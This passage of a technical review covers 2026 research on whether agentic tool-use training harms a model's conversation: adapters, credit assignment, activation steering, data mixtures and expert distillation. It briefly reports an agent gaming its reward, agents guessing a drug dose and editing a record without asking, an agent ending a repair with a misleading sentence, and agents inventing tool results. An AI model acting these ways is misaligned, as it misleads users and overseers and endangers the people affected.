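$$h' = Wh + B_u A_u h,$$

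where $u$ is the type of the current token and $B_u A_u$ is the matching adapter, the product of two thin matrices. The model switches adapters when it writes the marker that opens a search. Updates from calls never touch the weights that write the rest.

The table shows average exact-match accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks. The shared-weight models come from Search-R1, Jin and colleagues' method, which trains all tokens together. PPO is an RL algorithm that, unlike GRPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward.

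| Starting model | Shared weights, PPO | Shared weights, GRPO | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.399 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.405 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.385 | 0.396 | 0.420 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.431 | 0.350 | 0.416 |

DART beat shared GRPO training in all four cases, by an average of 6.4 points. But Li and colleagues took the shared-weight scores from Jin and colleagues' paper, so differences in setup could explain some of the gap.

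One control was an ordinary single adapter of rank 16, the same total rank as DART's two adapters of rank 8. (Rank limits how many independent directions an adapter can use to change a layer's output.) This single adapter scored about the same as Search-R1, so DART's improvement didn't come from having an adapter or freezing the rest of the network. With the 3B Instruct model, soft routing, which blends adapters instead of assigning each token to one, scored 0.362, about 40% of the way from shared training to DART. Two separate models, one for tool calls and one for other text, usually did best, and DART came close to them.

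In another, more direct test of what the agent writes outside its calls, Li and colleagues gave DART the exact passages that Search-R1 had retrieved and had it write the answer. DART was still more accurate than Search-R1 on both datasets they tested. It also retrieved relevant passages more often when it searched for itself, so separation improved both its searching and its answers.

The objection to the coefficient doesn't undermine these results, which are decent evidence that these small agents lost some accuracy by sharing weights. The loss was smaller for the larger Instruct model, at 2.4 points compared with 6.3 for the smaller one. It was also avoidable, since shared training with PPO starting from the 7B base model scored 0.431, higher than DART with either 7B model. No one has shown that the loss persists in models hundreds of times larger, or that users would notice anything beyond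 wrong answers.

### Credit that falls on the wrong tokens

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows that a reward for the final answer can discourage tool calls even when most attempts succeed. Separate adapters might also help with this problem, which has little to do with incompatible skills.

Suppose three attempts at the export task each make one tool call, reply to the bookkeeper and succeed. A fourth makes five calls, replies and fails. The version of GRPO in the paper counts each attempt's reward once per turn. The successful attempts together contribute six turns with reward 1 and the failed attempt contributes six with reward 0, so the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. If every call and reply is 40 tokens long, the calls get 120 tokens of positive credit and 200 of negative, a net of −80, while the replies get a net of +80.

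The paper proves that the net credit for tool calls within such a group is negative exactly when failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. Failed attempts often do, because agents tend to retry after an error. Averaging the update over all tokens gives long failures even more weight. In 73.6% of the batches examined, that weighting turned the credit for tool calls from positive to negative.

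When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with a code tool, accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a model without tools. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but a smaller share of its calls ran successfully. Average accuracy rose by 3.6 points over the standard method with a correction that offsets the negative credit, favours calls where they led to more reward, and replays calls from successful attempts. The correction did not use separate adapters.

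When the same weights produce tool calls and other text, assigning credit for the calls badly during training can also disrupt the model's reasoning and replies. DART would limit that damage to the tool calls, which may explain part of its advantage. If so, better credit assignment might work equally well.

In the export example, rewarding finished tasks pushes the model towards replying and away from calling tools, which also complicates the idea that agentic training always favours action over speech. But that reward doesn't make the reply more useful, so it still doesn't help the bookkeeper.

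### The direction that opens a tool call

An agent has to choose between acting and speaking. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for that choice in the activations of trained models. At each layer, a transformer holds for every token a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers use and add to. A direction in the residual stream is a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers.

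Their main model, Qwen3-8B, opens each tool call with a special marker, so its first token shows whether it is calling a tool or writing text. They built pairs of coding prompts that differ in one word. For example, "Save the function body in solve.py" makes the model call a file-writing tool, while "Explore the function body in solve.py" makes it answer in text. They kept 500 pairs in which changing the verb changed the model's choice, and used 300 to find the direction and 200 to test it.

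They then ran an "explore" prompt but replaced the model's internal state at one layer and position with the state from the matching "save" prompt. At layer 24 of 36, replacing the state at the last position of the prompt produced a tool call every time. The tool-call direction is the average difference between the two states at that point. Adding it to the "explore" prompts raised the tool-call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the "save" prompts lowered it from 100% to 0%.

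Gong and colleagues had selected the pairs for this contrast, so such perfect results are weak evidence about ordinary use. Their tests on τ²-bench are more informative. This benchmark simulates customer service, where an agent talks to a simulated user and can also look things up or change an account. The conversations ran to thousands of tokens, and Qwen3-8B had between 16 and 43 tools available. They intervened at the agent's next decision, leaving the conversation unchanged, and compared the effect of their direction with that of a random one of equal length.

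| Model | Calls stopped by removing the direction | Calls stopped by removing a random direction | Replies turned into calls by adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 17.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 0.5% | 92.0% |
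| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 2.0% | 45.0% |

The fitted direction influences whether a model acts or speaks, though how much varies. Adding a random direction never turned a reply into a tool call in any of the seven models. For Qwen3-8B, a direction found in coding prompts still worked on telecom conversations. The test was less demanding for Qwen3.5-4B because its direction came from telecom conversations, but adding it changed only 7.5% of replies.

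The experiment records only how the agent's next turn begins. An agent that stops calling tools may ask the user a good question, give up, or make something up, and all three would count as successful interventions. In software where messages to the user are themselves tool calls, the direction wouldn't separate acting from speaking.

### What "suppression" refers to

Gong and colleagues describe the direction as "shaped by suppression", meaning that certain requests suppress a tendency to call tools, not that agentic models suppress conversation.

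The model's tendency to call tools depends heavily on the prompt. With the full set of role instructions, tool descriptions and formatting rules, the average call probability was 0.85 for neutral verbs such as "consider" or "handle" and 0.004 for verbs like "explore" and "discuss". For both kinds of verb, the probability was close to 1 with only the template that shows how to format a call, and practically zero without that template. The tool descriptions made the model more sensitive to what the user had asked for.

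To see how the verbs produce this difference, the researchers broke some of the network's computations into 655,360 simpler features, each of which responds to certain inputs and adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream. On "explore" and "discuss" prompts, a group of features associated with not needing to act added patterns that opposed the tool-call direction. Switching off five of the strongest raised the call rate on those prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%. Switching off random features from the same layers did not raise it (2.5%).

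So suppression is only one of the mechanisms. Features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active on execution prompts. The five switched-off features accounted for only about 9% of the difference.

The model's default of calling tools depended on whether a tool could do what the user asked. Greetings and unrelated questions produced no calls. Requests with the verb "review" led to a call 4% of the time when the only tool could write files, and every time when the tool could submit a review.

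### Has training moved the balance away from the user?

These experiments don't show that training for autonomous tool use makes models worse in conversation. Gong and colleagues studied finished models and didn't compare any of them with a version from before agentic training. The models must have learned at some stage to treat a formatting template as a cue to act, but that could have happened in supervised fine-tuning or in RL. The experiments also don't show whether this tendency is stronger than it should be.

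Some released models call tools often and others rarely. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tested five models with a neutral system prompt and found that they called a tool on anywhere from 7% to 83% of questions. The lowest and highest rates both came from the Qwen3 family. They also found a similar direction using a different method. They ranked ordinary questions by how likely the model was to start a tool call, then subtracted the average internal state for the least likely questions from that for the most likely.

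Steering the model that rarely called its tools towards using them also raised its accuracy on questions about obscure facts, from 29% with no searches to 56% with about one search per question. Shifting a model towards acting can therefore help users who want a fact the model doesn't know.

An agent can speak to the user in more than one way instead of calling a tool. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), Chen, Siu and colleagues also studied models that announce each step with a heading, such as "search", "code" or "ask user". They extracted a separate direction in the model's activations for each kind of step. In all five models, the directions for search and code were the most alike, and the direction for asking the user was less similar to either. An agent could become more willing to write text without becoming more willing to ask the user questions.

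Even asking more questions may not help. On requests with missing details, steering Llama-3.1-8B away from questions cut its tool use from 3.8 to 1.3 calls per request, and one measure of how many details it recovered fell from 55 to 16. Steering it toward questions raised tool use to 4.2 calls, but the same measure fell to 15. The model tried to consult the user more often but got less information, perhaps because the steering disrupted the content of its questions as well as their number.

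Researchers could settle whether the balance has moved by comparing checkpoints from before and after agentic training. They would need some requests where the right next step is a message to the user, such as the bookkeeper's ambiguous date format, and others where it is a tool call. They would also need to find the direction separately in each checkpoint, since training may have changed it. If the model made more calls only where action was needed, it would have become a better agent. If it also began calling tools where it used to ask the bookkeeper and still should, training would have moved the balance away from talking to the user.

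## Mixing agent data with conversation data

A post-training mixture is the set of datasets used in one stage of training and the proportion of each. Developers can change those proportions more easily than they can redesign a reward. They can also test directly whether agent data harms conversation by training the same model with and without the agent data.

### A fifth of the data

An early version of that test dates from 2023. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, collected 1,866 agent trajectories for tasks such as online shopping and database queries. GPT-4 had produced most of them, and the researchers kept only attempts that had gone well. They mixed these with about 61,000 ordinary conversations between people and ChatGPT, then fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 on the loss

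$$\mathcal{L} = -\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - (1-\eta)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the share of agent data. They tried every share from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the smallest model and settled on 0.2, which did best on agent tasks that were not in the training data. They didn't choose the ratio for its effect on conversation. Agent trajectories made up only 3% of the pool, so at a 20% share each one came up about eight times as often as the average conversation.

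The table's general score combines tests of knowledge, maths and code with MT-Bench, which grades replies in short conversations from 1 to 10. A general score of 1 is the average of the models in the comparison.

| Llama 2 size | Before training | General data only | Mixture | Agent data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 13B | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 70B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

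Adding agent data to the general data appears to have helped the 13B model and hurt the 70B model, though differences this small may be noise. The 13B model's score fell from 0.74 to 0.69 after training on the mixture, but it fell further, to 0.63, with general data alone. The 70B model's score rose slightly after training on the mixture, but it would have risen more with general data alone. Comparing each model's scores before and after training on the mixture therefore gives the wrong sign for the agent data's effect in both cases.

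Training on agent data alone severely weakened the two smaller models, even on unfamiliar agent tasks, where the 7B model's score fell from 0.38 to 0.09. The models seem to have learned the six training tasks at the expense of nearly everything else, rather than trading conversation for general agentic skill. The 70B model did much better, and its score on unfamiliar agent tasks rose from 0.51 to 0.87.

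Later work changed the content of the agent data as well as its share. *Agent-FLAN* (2024) argues that agent trajectories mix reasoning with rigid output formats, which makes them unlike pre-training text. It separates the two and brings the training examples closer to that text. It also reports that earlier methods made models hallucinate more, which harms conversation because an agent that invents a tool result will pass it on to the user.

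### Shares by example and by token

Reflection AI's Beam offers a recent mixture in unusual detail. Before RL, Reflection AI fine-tuned Beam's alignment teacher, the expert for conversation and safety, on these data:

| Data | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the agentic teacher | 58.0% | 56.2% |
| User-agent collaboration and tool use | 17.3% | 10.0% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 15.1% | 24.5% |
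| Long-document questions | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn instruction-following | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Safety, knowledge limits and identity | 3.0% | 0.2% |

The mixture contains more examples of collaboration with users than of conversation, but conversation has about two and a half times as many tokens because the average conversation is nearly three times as long as the average collaboration trace. Long examples have more influence if the training code averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, whereas every example counts equally if the code averages within each example first. Even the token share can mislead, since training usually excludes user messages and tool results from the loss. Two training runs with "20% agent data" can therefore be quite different.

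More than half of the conversation expert's examples came from the agentic expert's data, which includes software engineering, science and terminal use. Reflection AI says this overlap sped up the later merging of the two experts and gave the alignment teacher a better start for learning to work with users, but it gives no figures for either effect. In human ratings, Beam later won 56.3% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, another open model, on open-ended prompts. This shows that a model can converse well after training on a large share of agentic data, but the same model might have done better with less.

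A habit also spread from one part of Beam's training mixture to another. Some of the agentic collaboration tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing details. After training on them, it began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection AI added two graders to its preference reward, one to penalize needless content such as these questions and one to penalize asking for clarification instead of answering.

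### What an ablation has to hold fixed

An ablation removes one ingredient and measures what changes. Suppose a developer trains on 80 million tokens of conversation and wants to know what agent data would do. There are several possible comparisons:

| Run | Conversation tokens | Agent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 million | none |
| B | 64 million | 16 million |
| C | 80 million | 20 million |
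| D | 100 million | none |

Runs A and B train on the same number of tokens, but if B converses worse, the cause could be the 16 million tokens of conversation it lacks. Run C keeps all the conversation data. Its baselines are run A, which lacks the extra training, and run D, which trains on as many tokens as C, all of them conversation. Any difference between A and C includes the effect of training for longer.

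Every run also has to start from the same checkpoint, because a finished chat model has much more conversational skill to lose than a base model.

Data quality is harder to control. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found stock refusals in 1,751 of 15,001 public tool-use trajectories, or about 12%. A model trained on the raw data might learn to refuse requests, and a developer could easily blame tool-use training for the refusals. The cleaned mixture dropped those trajectories and limited the examples in which the model's first turn made no tool call. The raw and cleaned mixtures each have almost exactly 21,000 examples, so quantity can't explain a difference between models trained on them.

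Other recent studies also control their comparisons carefully. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compares SFT and RL with a combination of both. It splits the training examples between the two stages of the combined runs so that those runs don't get more data, and it uses the same system prompt and tool format in training and testing. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) cuts every training set to 7,000 examples to separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity, though the number of tokens can still differ. These studies were designed to explain tool-use scores, but the same controls would work for conversation.

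An ablation that stops at SFT can also miss effects that appear only during RL. Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in Beam's conversation examples to make it shorter and less formulaic. Scores right after SFT didn't change, but the model then improved much faster under the same RL recipe.

### Dialogue systems and tool callers

In *Can a Single Model Master Both Multi-turn Conversations and Tool Use?*, Acikgoz, Greer and colleagues (2025) ran the ablation closest to this report's question. They start from the claim that systems built for dialogue fail at tool calling, and vice versa. Their CoALM models are versions of Llama fine-tuned on both dialogue and tool calling.

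MultiWOZ tests dialogue in which a user books hotels, trains and restaurants over several turns. "Success" is the percentage of dialogues in which the user gets what they wanted. "Tracking" is the percentage of turns at which the model has all the user's requirements right. API-Bank, used here at its easier level, compares tool calls with reference answers, and BFCL is a broader test of tool calls.

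| Model | Built for | Success | Tracking | API-Bank | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNCTOD | dialogue | 44.4 | 37.9 | 3.9 | not given |
| NC-Latent-TOD | dialogue | 68.3 | 39.7 | 3.2 | not given |
| Hammer 2.0 7B | tool calls | 23.5 | 21.7 | 90.1 | 52.1 |
| ToolACE | tool calls | 18.0 | 34.4 | 81.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | general use | 19.9 | 26.3 | 72.7 | 49.8 |
| CoALM 8B | both | 51.6 | 30.4 | 92.8 | 54.1 |
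| Llama 3.3 70B | general use | 67.6 | 40.8 | not given | 51.4 |
| CoALM 70B | both | 69.4 | 43.8 | 92.7 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | general use | 75.5 | 36.9 | not given | 59.8 |

The first half of the claim holds up, since the dialogue systems score almost nothing on API-Bank, where an ordinary Llama model scores 72.7. The evidence is weaker for the second half, in which Acikgoz and colleagues write that optimizing for tool calls impairs dialogue. Of the tool-calling models Hammer and ToolACE, one has a higher success rate than the ordinary Llama and the other a lower one, and ToolACE tracks requirements better than the Llama does. It seems more likely that Hammer and ToolACE never learned this kind of dialogue than that tool training made them worse at it. Two other tool-calling models, Granite and CodeActAgent, do score lower, at about 10% success, but this can't show a decline without scores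 for the models they started from.

CoALM 8B is far better than Llama 3.1 8B at dialogue and somewhat better at tool calls. The 70B model improves on Llama 3.3 70B by only 1.8 points in dialogue, because Llama was already good at dialogue. CoALM 70B beats GPT-4o on BFCL and at tracking the user's requirements, but not on task success, although the paper claims that CoALM outperforms GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

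The training data had three parts:

- 13,028 single requests, each paired with a structured record of what the user wants (4% of examples, 6% of tokens).
- 216,319 function-calling examples, taken from the data behind Hammer and ToolACE (69% of examples, 66% of tokens).
- 82,236 examples from multi-turn conversations with tool calls, in which GPT-4o had added reasoning before each call and each reply (26% of examples, 28% of tokens).

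Acikgoz and colleagues removed each part in turn and retrained the 8B model. (The paper gives two slightly different BFCL scores for the full version, and this table uses the one from the ablation.)

| Training data | Success | Tracking | API-Bank | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 19.9 | 26.3 | 72.7 | 49.8 |
| All three parts | 51.6 | 30.4 | 92.8 | 53.7 |
| Without function calling | 46.0 | 28.5 | 45.5 | 35.4 |
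| Without request records | 42.0 | 19.4 | 92.7 | 54.1 |
| Without multi-turn tool use | 50.0 | 34.5 | 91.3 | 56.6 |

Removing the function-calling data lowered the model's dialogue scores by 5.6 points on success and 1.9 on tracking. If training on tool use hurt dialogue, removing that data would have raised the scores. However, nothing replaced the removed data, so the model trained on 69% fewer examples, which could explain the drop. The function-calling examples are also much simpler than a long coding session, and booking a hotel tests only part of conversational responsiveness, mainly whether the model understands and remembers what the user wants.

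Training on dialogue damaged the model's tool use when the mixture contained no function-calling data. The model then scored 35.4 on BFCL, well below the Llama model it started from. Including function-calling data prevented the damage. A developer training agents might similarly protect conversation by including conversation data.

A dataset's share of the training examples is a poor guide to its influence. The request records were 4% of the examples and contained no conversation, yet removing them lowered success by 9.6 points and tracking by 11.0. The model probably learned from them how to write down a user's requirements, which is what the tracking score measures. The multi-turn data, the paper's main contribution, seems to have mattered much less. According to the text, removing it lowered success by 11.7 points, but the scores in the table differ by only 1.6. Tracking and BFCL scores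 both improved without it.

### Conversation scores beside tool-use scores

The next table compares the changes from both projects. The agent score for Llama 2 covers tasks that were not in the training data and uses the scale where 1 is average.

| Model | What changed | Agent or tool score | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | trained on 20% agent data | +0.29 | −0.15 (MT-Bench) |
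| Llama 2 13B | trained on 20% agent data | +0.29 | −0.08 (MT-Bench) |
| Llama 2 70B | trained on 20% agent data | +0.89 | +0.41 (MT-Bench) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | trained on the CoALM mixture | +4.3 (BFCL) | +31.7 (success) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | trained on the CoALM mixture | +9.1 (BFCL) | +1.8 (success) |
| CoALM 8B | function-calling data included | +18.3 (BFCL) | +5.6 (success) |

Conversation got worse in only two of the six comparisons, by at most 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. But the first five compare a model before and after training on a mixture of agent and conversation data, so the conversation data could be offsetting harm from the agent data. Only the last comparison isolates the agent data, and it doesn't hold the total amount of training data fixed.

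The table has no rows from 2026 because recent work on agent data tends not to test conversation. The ablation in the *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025) compares several versions of a tool-use dataset, but only on tool-use benchmarks. *MidTool* (2026) isolates the effect of data from an earlier stage of training by varying only that data and keeping the fine-tuning recipe fixed. It finds that only combining two kinds of tool-use data improves all eight of its scores, which all measure tool use.

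Tool-use scores can't substitute for missing conversation scores. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on conversations that begin with a vague request and continue with two follow-ups. Ranking the models by dialogue quality could give a very different order from ranking them by task success.

Some papers do check for losses in other abilities. *From Final Artifacts to Trajectories* (2026) trained several models on long research trajectories mixed with a modest amount of general data, and found no systematic decline in maths, knowledge, coding or instruction-following. But *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on a 7-billion-parameter open model for maths and web search, warns that heavy training on reasoning can make a model wordy and slightly worse at following strict instructions. Agentic mixtures often contain reasoning data, so these problems needn't come from tool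 calls.

### Text the model would not have written

Agent demonstrations often come from another model, as most did in AgentTuning. Their unfamiliar wording may harm the model being trained, independently of any effect of learning to use tools. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens in the demonstrations that differed from what the model confidently predicted. When they excluded the most extreme of these from the loss, the model kept nearly all of its general ability.

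Their full method gives each token a weight that depends on how uncertain the model is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \tilde H_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \tilde H_t \approx \frac{H_t}{3.0},$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy over the 20 likeliest next tokens and 3.0 is about the largest value it can take. If the model gives 98% to one word and 1% to each of two others, the entropy is 0.11 and the weight is about 0.04. If it is evenly split between five words, the weight is 0.54.

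On maths data, ordinary SFT lowered the general scores of three models by 3.2 to 6.0 points, while the weighted version lowered them by 1.0 to 3.9. The two methods' maths scores were within about a point of each other. Diao and colleagues report the same pattern for agent data. These results suggest that much of the loss is avoidable, but the general scores cover knowledge, instruction-following and a Chinese language test, so they don't show what happened to conversation. A developer could find out whether tool use or unfamiliar wording caused the loss by comparing training on another model's demonstrations with training on successful attempts that the model wrote itself.

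The method could preserve a bad habit if the model is confident in it. Suppose an agent is almost certain to edit the bookkeeper's file, but a demonstration shows it asking about the date format instead. The first token of that question conflicts with the model's confident prediction, so the method would give it very little weight. The model would keep its general knowledge, but it would also still fail to ask.

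### One stage after another

Developers can also train on different kinds of data in sequence, but later training sometimes erases what the model learned earlier. In RL experiments by Cai and colleagues, a stage of maths training erased the chat skill that Llama had just learned.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on half of a set of 144 simulated tool-use tasks and held out the other half for testing. He used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse attempts without a separate reward model. Some runs trained for safety and then for helpfulness, and others did the reverse.

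He measured how much of the first stage survived. If $S$ is the safety score after a given sequence of training, then

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the second stage of training removed none of the first stage's effect, and 0 means that it removed all of it. For example, if safety training alone led to a score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone to 1.5, a model that scored 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training would have a persistence of 0.84. Plaut found an average persistence of 0.84 at both of the training strengths he tried. When helpfulness training came first, only 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness remained after safety training.

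The study is about safety, which in these tasks often means asking the user for missing information. In one task, the user says that a patient needs a larger dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the dose. Before safety training, one model guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and changed the record. After training, it asked for the dose. Plaut notes that all 19 open models he examined tended to act at the first opportunity instead of looking for the missing information. However, an agent that refuses the task also gets the top safety score, so some of the safe behavior that persisted may have been refusal.

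The two orders may also have produced different results because Plaut's helpfulness training was weak, a possibility he hasn't ruled out. Weak training would have left the effects of almost any earlier training intact.

Training for safety and helpfulness together didn't improve the trade-off between them. Across all the runs, models that became safer also became less helpful, and the combined runs followed the same trend. Yet the training data included attempts that did well on both, for example by looking up missing information before acting. The combined runs had far fewer training pairs, which may be why the models didn't learn to do this.

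To adapt this experiment to conversation, researchers could first train a model to ask questions like the one about the bookkeeper's date format. They could then train it on coding tasks with no user and count how often it still asks such questions.

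## Training separate experts and merging them

A developer can keep agentic training and conversation training from interfering with each other by running them on separate copies of the same model. One copy becomes an expert at agentic work and the other at conversation. Agentic RL can't erase the conversation expert's habits because it changes a different set of weights. But users want one model, so the developer still has to combine the two experts, and both skills then have to fit into one set of weights.

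In 2026, several developers trained separate experts and merged them into one model. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent built from five experts, and Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger model built from twelve. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) mention in *Open-MOPD* that DeepSeek-V4 was built from more than ten experts and Kimi K3 from nine. Both are open models from China.

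### Why developers train experts apart

The reasons for training experts separately are mostly practical. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* that each expert can have its own algorithm, prompts, rewards and infrastructure, and that teams can work in parallel. With joint training, changing the recipe for one skill may mean retuning the whole run.

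Reflection AI used very different recipes for the two experts behind Beam. It trained the agentic expert for weeks on nearly a million tasks with automatic checks. In about one training step in five, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. It trained the alignment expert in shorter runs with regular human evaluations, so it could adjust subjective criteria and catch the model gaming its reward. Human raters would struggle to steer a run like the agentic expert's.

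Starting the conversational expert from a fresh copy may also help it learn. During Beam's agentic RL, the text of final answers became much more predictable, with the typical probability of each chosen token rising from about 78% to 94%. Cai and colleagues suspected that chat training works poorly on a model whose attempts are all alike, and Beam's alignment expert avoided that risk by starting from an earlier checkpoint. The increased predictability may be harmless, though, since answers to maths problems should be predictable once the model has worked them out, and the reasoning text became slightly less predictable over the same period.

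These reasons for training separate experts would apply even if agentic training did not damage conversation. A laboratory could choose the method for convenience alone, so its popularity is weak evidence that the skills interfere with each other.

### The see-saw effect

One cheap way to combine experts is to add up their weight changes. If $\theta_0$ is the shared starting model and $\theta_d$ is the expert for skill $d$, task arithmetic computes

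$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_0 + \sum_d c_d\,(\theta_d - \theta_0),$$

where the coefficient $c_d$ sets how much of each expert to include. This takes minutes on an ordinary processor and needs no further training, although finding good coefficients means testing many candidates.

KwaiKAT warns that such merging methods, like fine-tuning on one domain after another, often suffer from a see-saw effect, in which improving one domain degrades another. It argues that this happens because adding the experts' weights together disrupts structures each expert relies on, and because fine-tuning a model on the experts' text leaves it unprepared for the situations its own text leads to.

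KwaiKAT gives no scores for the methods it rejected, but experiments by Xie and colleagues clearly show the see-saw, in which improving some skills weakens another. They merged three agents built from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each for database queries, household tasks in a text simulation, and online shopping. With one set of coefficients, the merged model kept 37% of the database expert's improvement, 84% of the household expert's and 91% of the shopping expert's. Slightly larger coefficients for the household and shopping experts raised their figures to 88% and 95% but lowered the database figure to 10%.

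With an 8-billion-parameter model and well-chosen coefficients, the trade-off disappeared, and the merged model matched or beat all three experts on the validation tasks. Too large a coefficient can also ruin the skill it is meant to add. In a different merge of the 8-billion-parameter model, raising the maths coefficient from 1.3 to 1.6 left it worse at maths than before any expert training. This fits Ding and colleagues' account of curvature, in which a large change to the weights does damage that a small one doesn't.

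The see-saw effect is therefore real, but it depends on the model and the merging method. Neither group observed it between agentic skill and conversation. KwaiKAT's five experts cover software engineering, general agentic work, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge, and its published benchmarks test only coding and tool use.

### Learning from several teachers

KwaiKAT, Upstage and Reflection AI instead chose multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which trains a new model, the student, to imitate whichever expert suits the task.

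The student first attempts a task, writing every token and making every tool call. The training system then picks one expert as the teacher, according to the type of task. The teacher reads the student's attempt and, at each position, supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The quantity to minimise is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over all $N$ tokens that the student wrote in a batch:

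$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{T_i}(\cdot \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the student's attempt at task $x_i$, $\pi_{T_i}$ is the teacher chosen for that task, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the student's and teacher's distributions match. "Reverse" means the weights are the student's probabilities, so the penalty is heaviest where the student is likely to produce a token that the teacher would not.

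Suppose the student has seen the failed export test and has two possible next tokens: "Which", which opens a question to the bookkeeper, and the marker that opens a tool call. It gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The alignment expert would give them 0.8 and 0.2, so the divergence is

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 0.83.$$

If the student and teacher agree exactly on the second token, its term is zero and the average over the two tokens is 0.42. Training then makes the question more likely. Whether the student learns to ask depends on which teacher the system picks. If it had picked the agentic expert, which gives the two options probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence at the first token would be only 0.04, and training would make the question slightly less likely.

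This signal is much more detailed than the reward in agentic RL, which raises or lowers the probability of every token in a rollout together. The student gets no reward for a repair that passes the tests, and if it ends that repair with a misleading sentence, the signal corrects the sentence as long as the teacher would have written something more honest.

Reverse KL has a weakness when the student has almost lost a habit. If the student asks with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$, the push on the student's log-odds of asking is

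$$p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right].$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ also slows the return of rare behaviours in RL. If the teacher asks 80% of the time ($q = 0.8$), the push is 0.44 when the student asks 20% of the time ($p = 0.2$) and 0.06 when it asks 1% of the time ($p = 0.01$). Fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote gives an average push of $q - p$, which is 0.79 when $p = 0.01$.

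KwaiKAT and Reflection AI both begin with such fine-tuning so that the student starts close to its teachers, because a teacher's predictions become unreliable on text unlike its own. KwaiKAT also compares the tokens that student and teacher rank highest at each position. It gives less weight to positions where the two lists barely overlap, and if the overlap stays too low for long enough, it ignores the rest of the attempt. This makes training on long tasks more stable. But the report to the user comes at the end of an attempt, so when KwaiKAT ignores the rest of an attempt, the student doesn't learn from that report.

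### Beam's two experts

Reflection AI trained both of Beam's experts from the same checkpoint, taken before any post-training. The agentic expert learned coding, terminal use, maths, science, search, office work and general tool use. The alignment expert learned conversation, instruction-following, long-document work, safety, and admitting when it doesn't know something.

The student started from the same checkpoint and first trained on both experts' fine-tuning data, including the mixture described earlier, and on new text the experts had written. According to Reflection AI, this training alone did not match both experts' performance, and distillation closed most of the remaining gap.

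During distillation, the agentic expert supervised all coding, terminal, maths, science and search tasks. The alignment expert supervised all conversation, safety and identity tasks, and all questions that tested the limits of the model's knowledge. Each supervised half of the instruction-following and long-document questions. On one group of tool-use tasks, the agentic expert supervised 60% of attempts and the alignment expert 40%, because these tasks need both multi-step reasoning and attention to complex instructions.

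| Test | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 80.6 | – | 81.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder repairs) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| DeepSWE (long coding tasks) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 77.7 | – | 80.1 |
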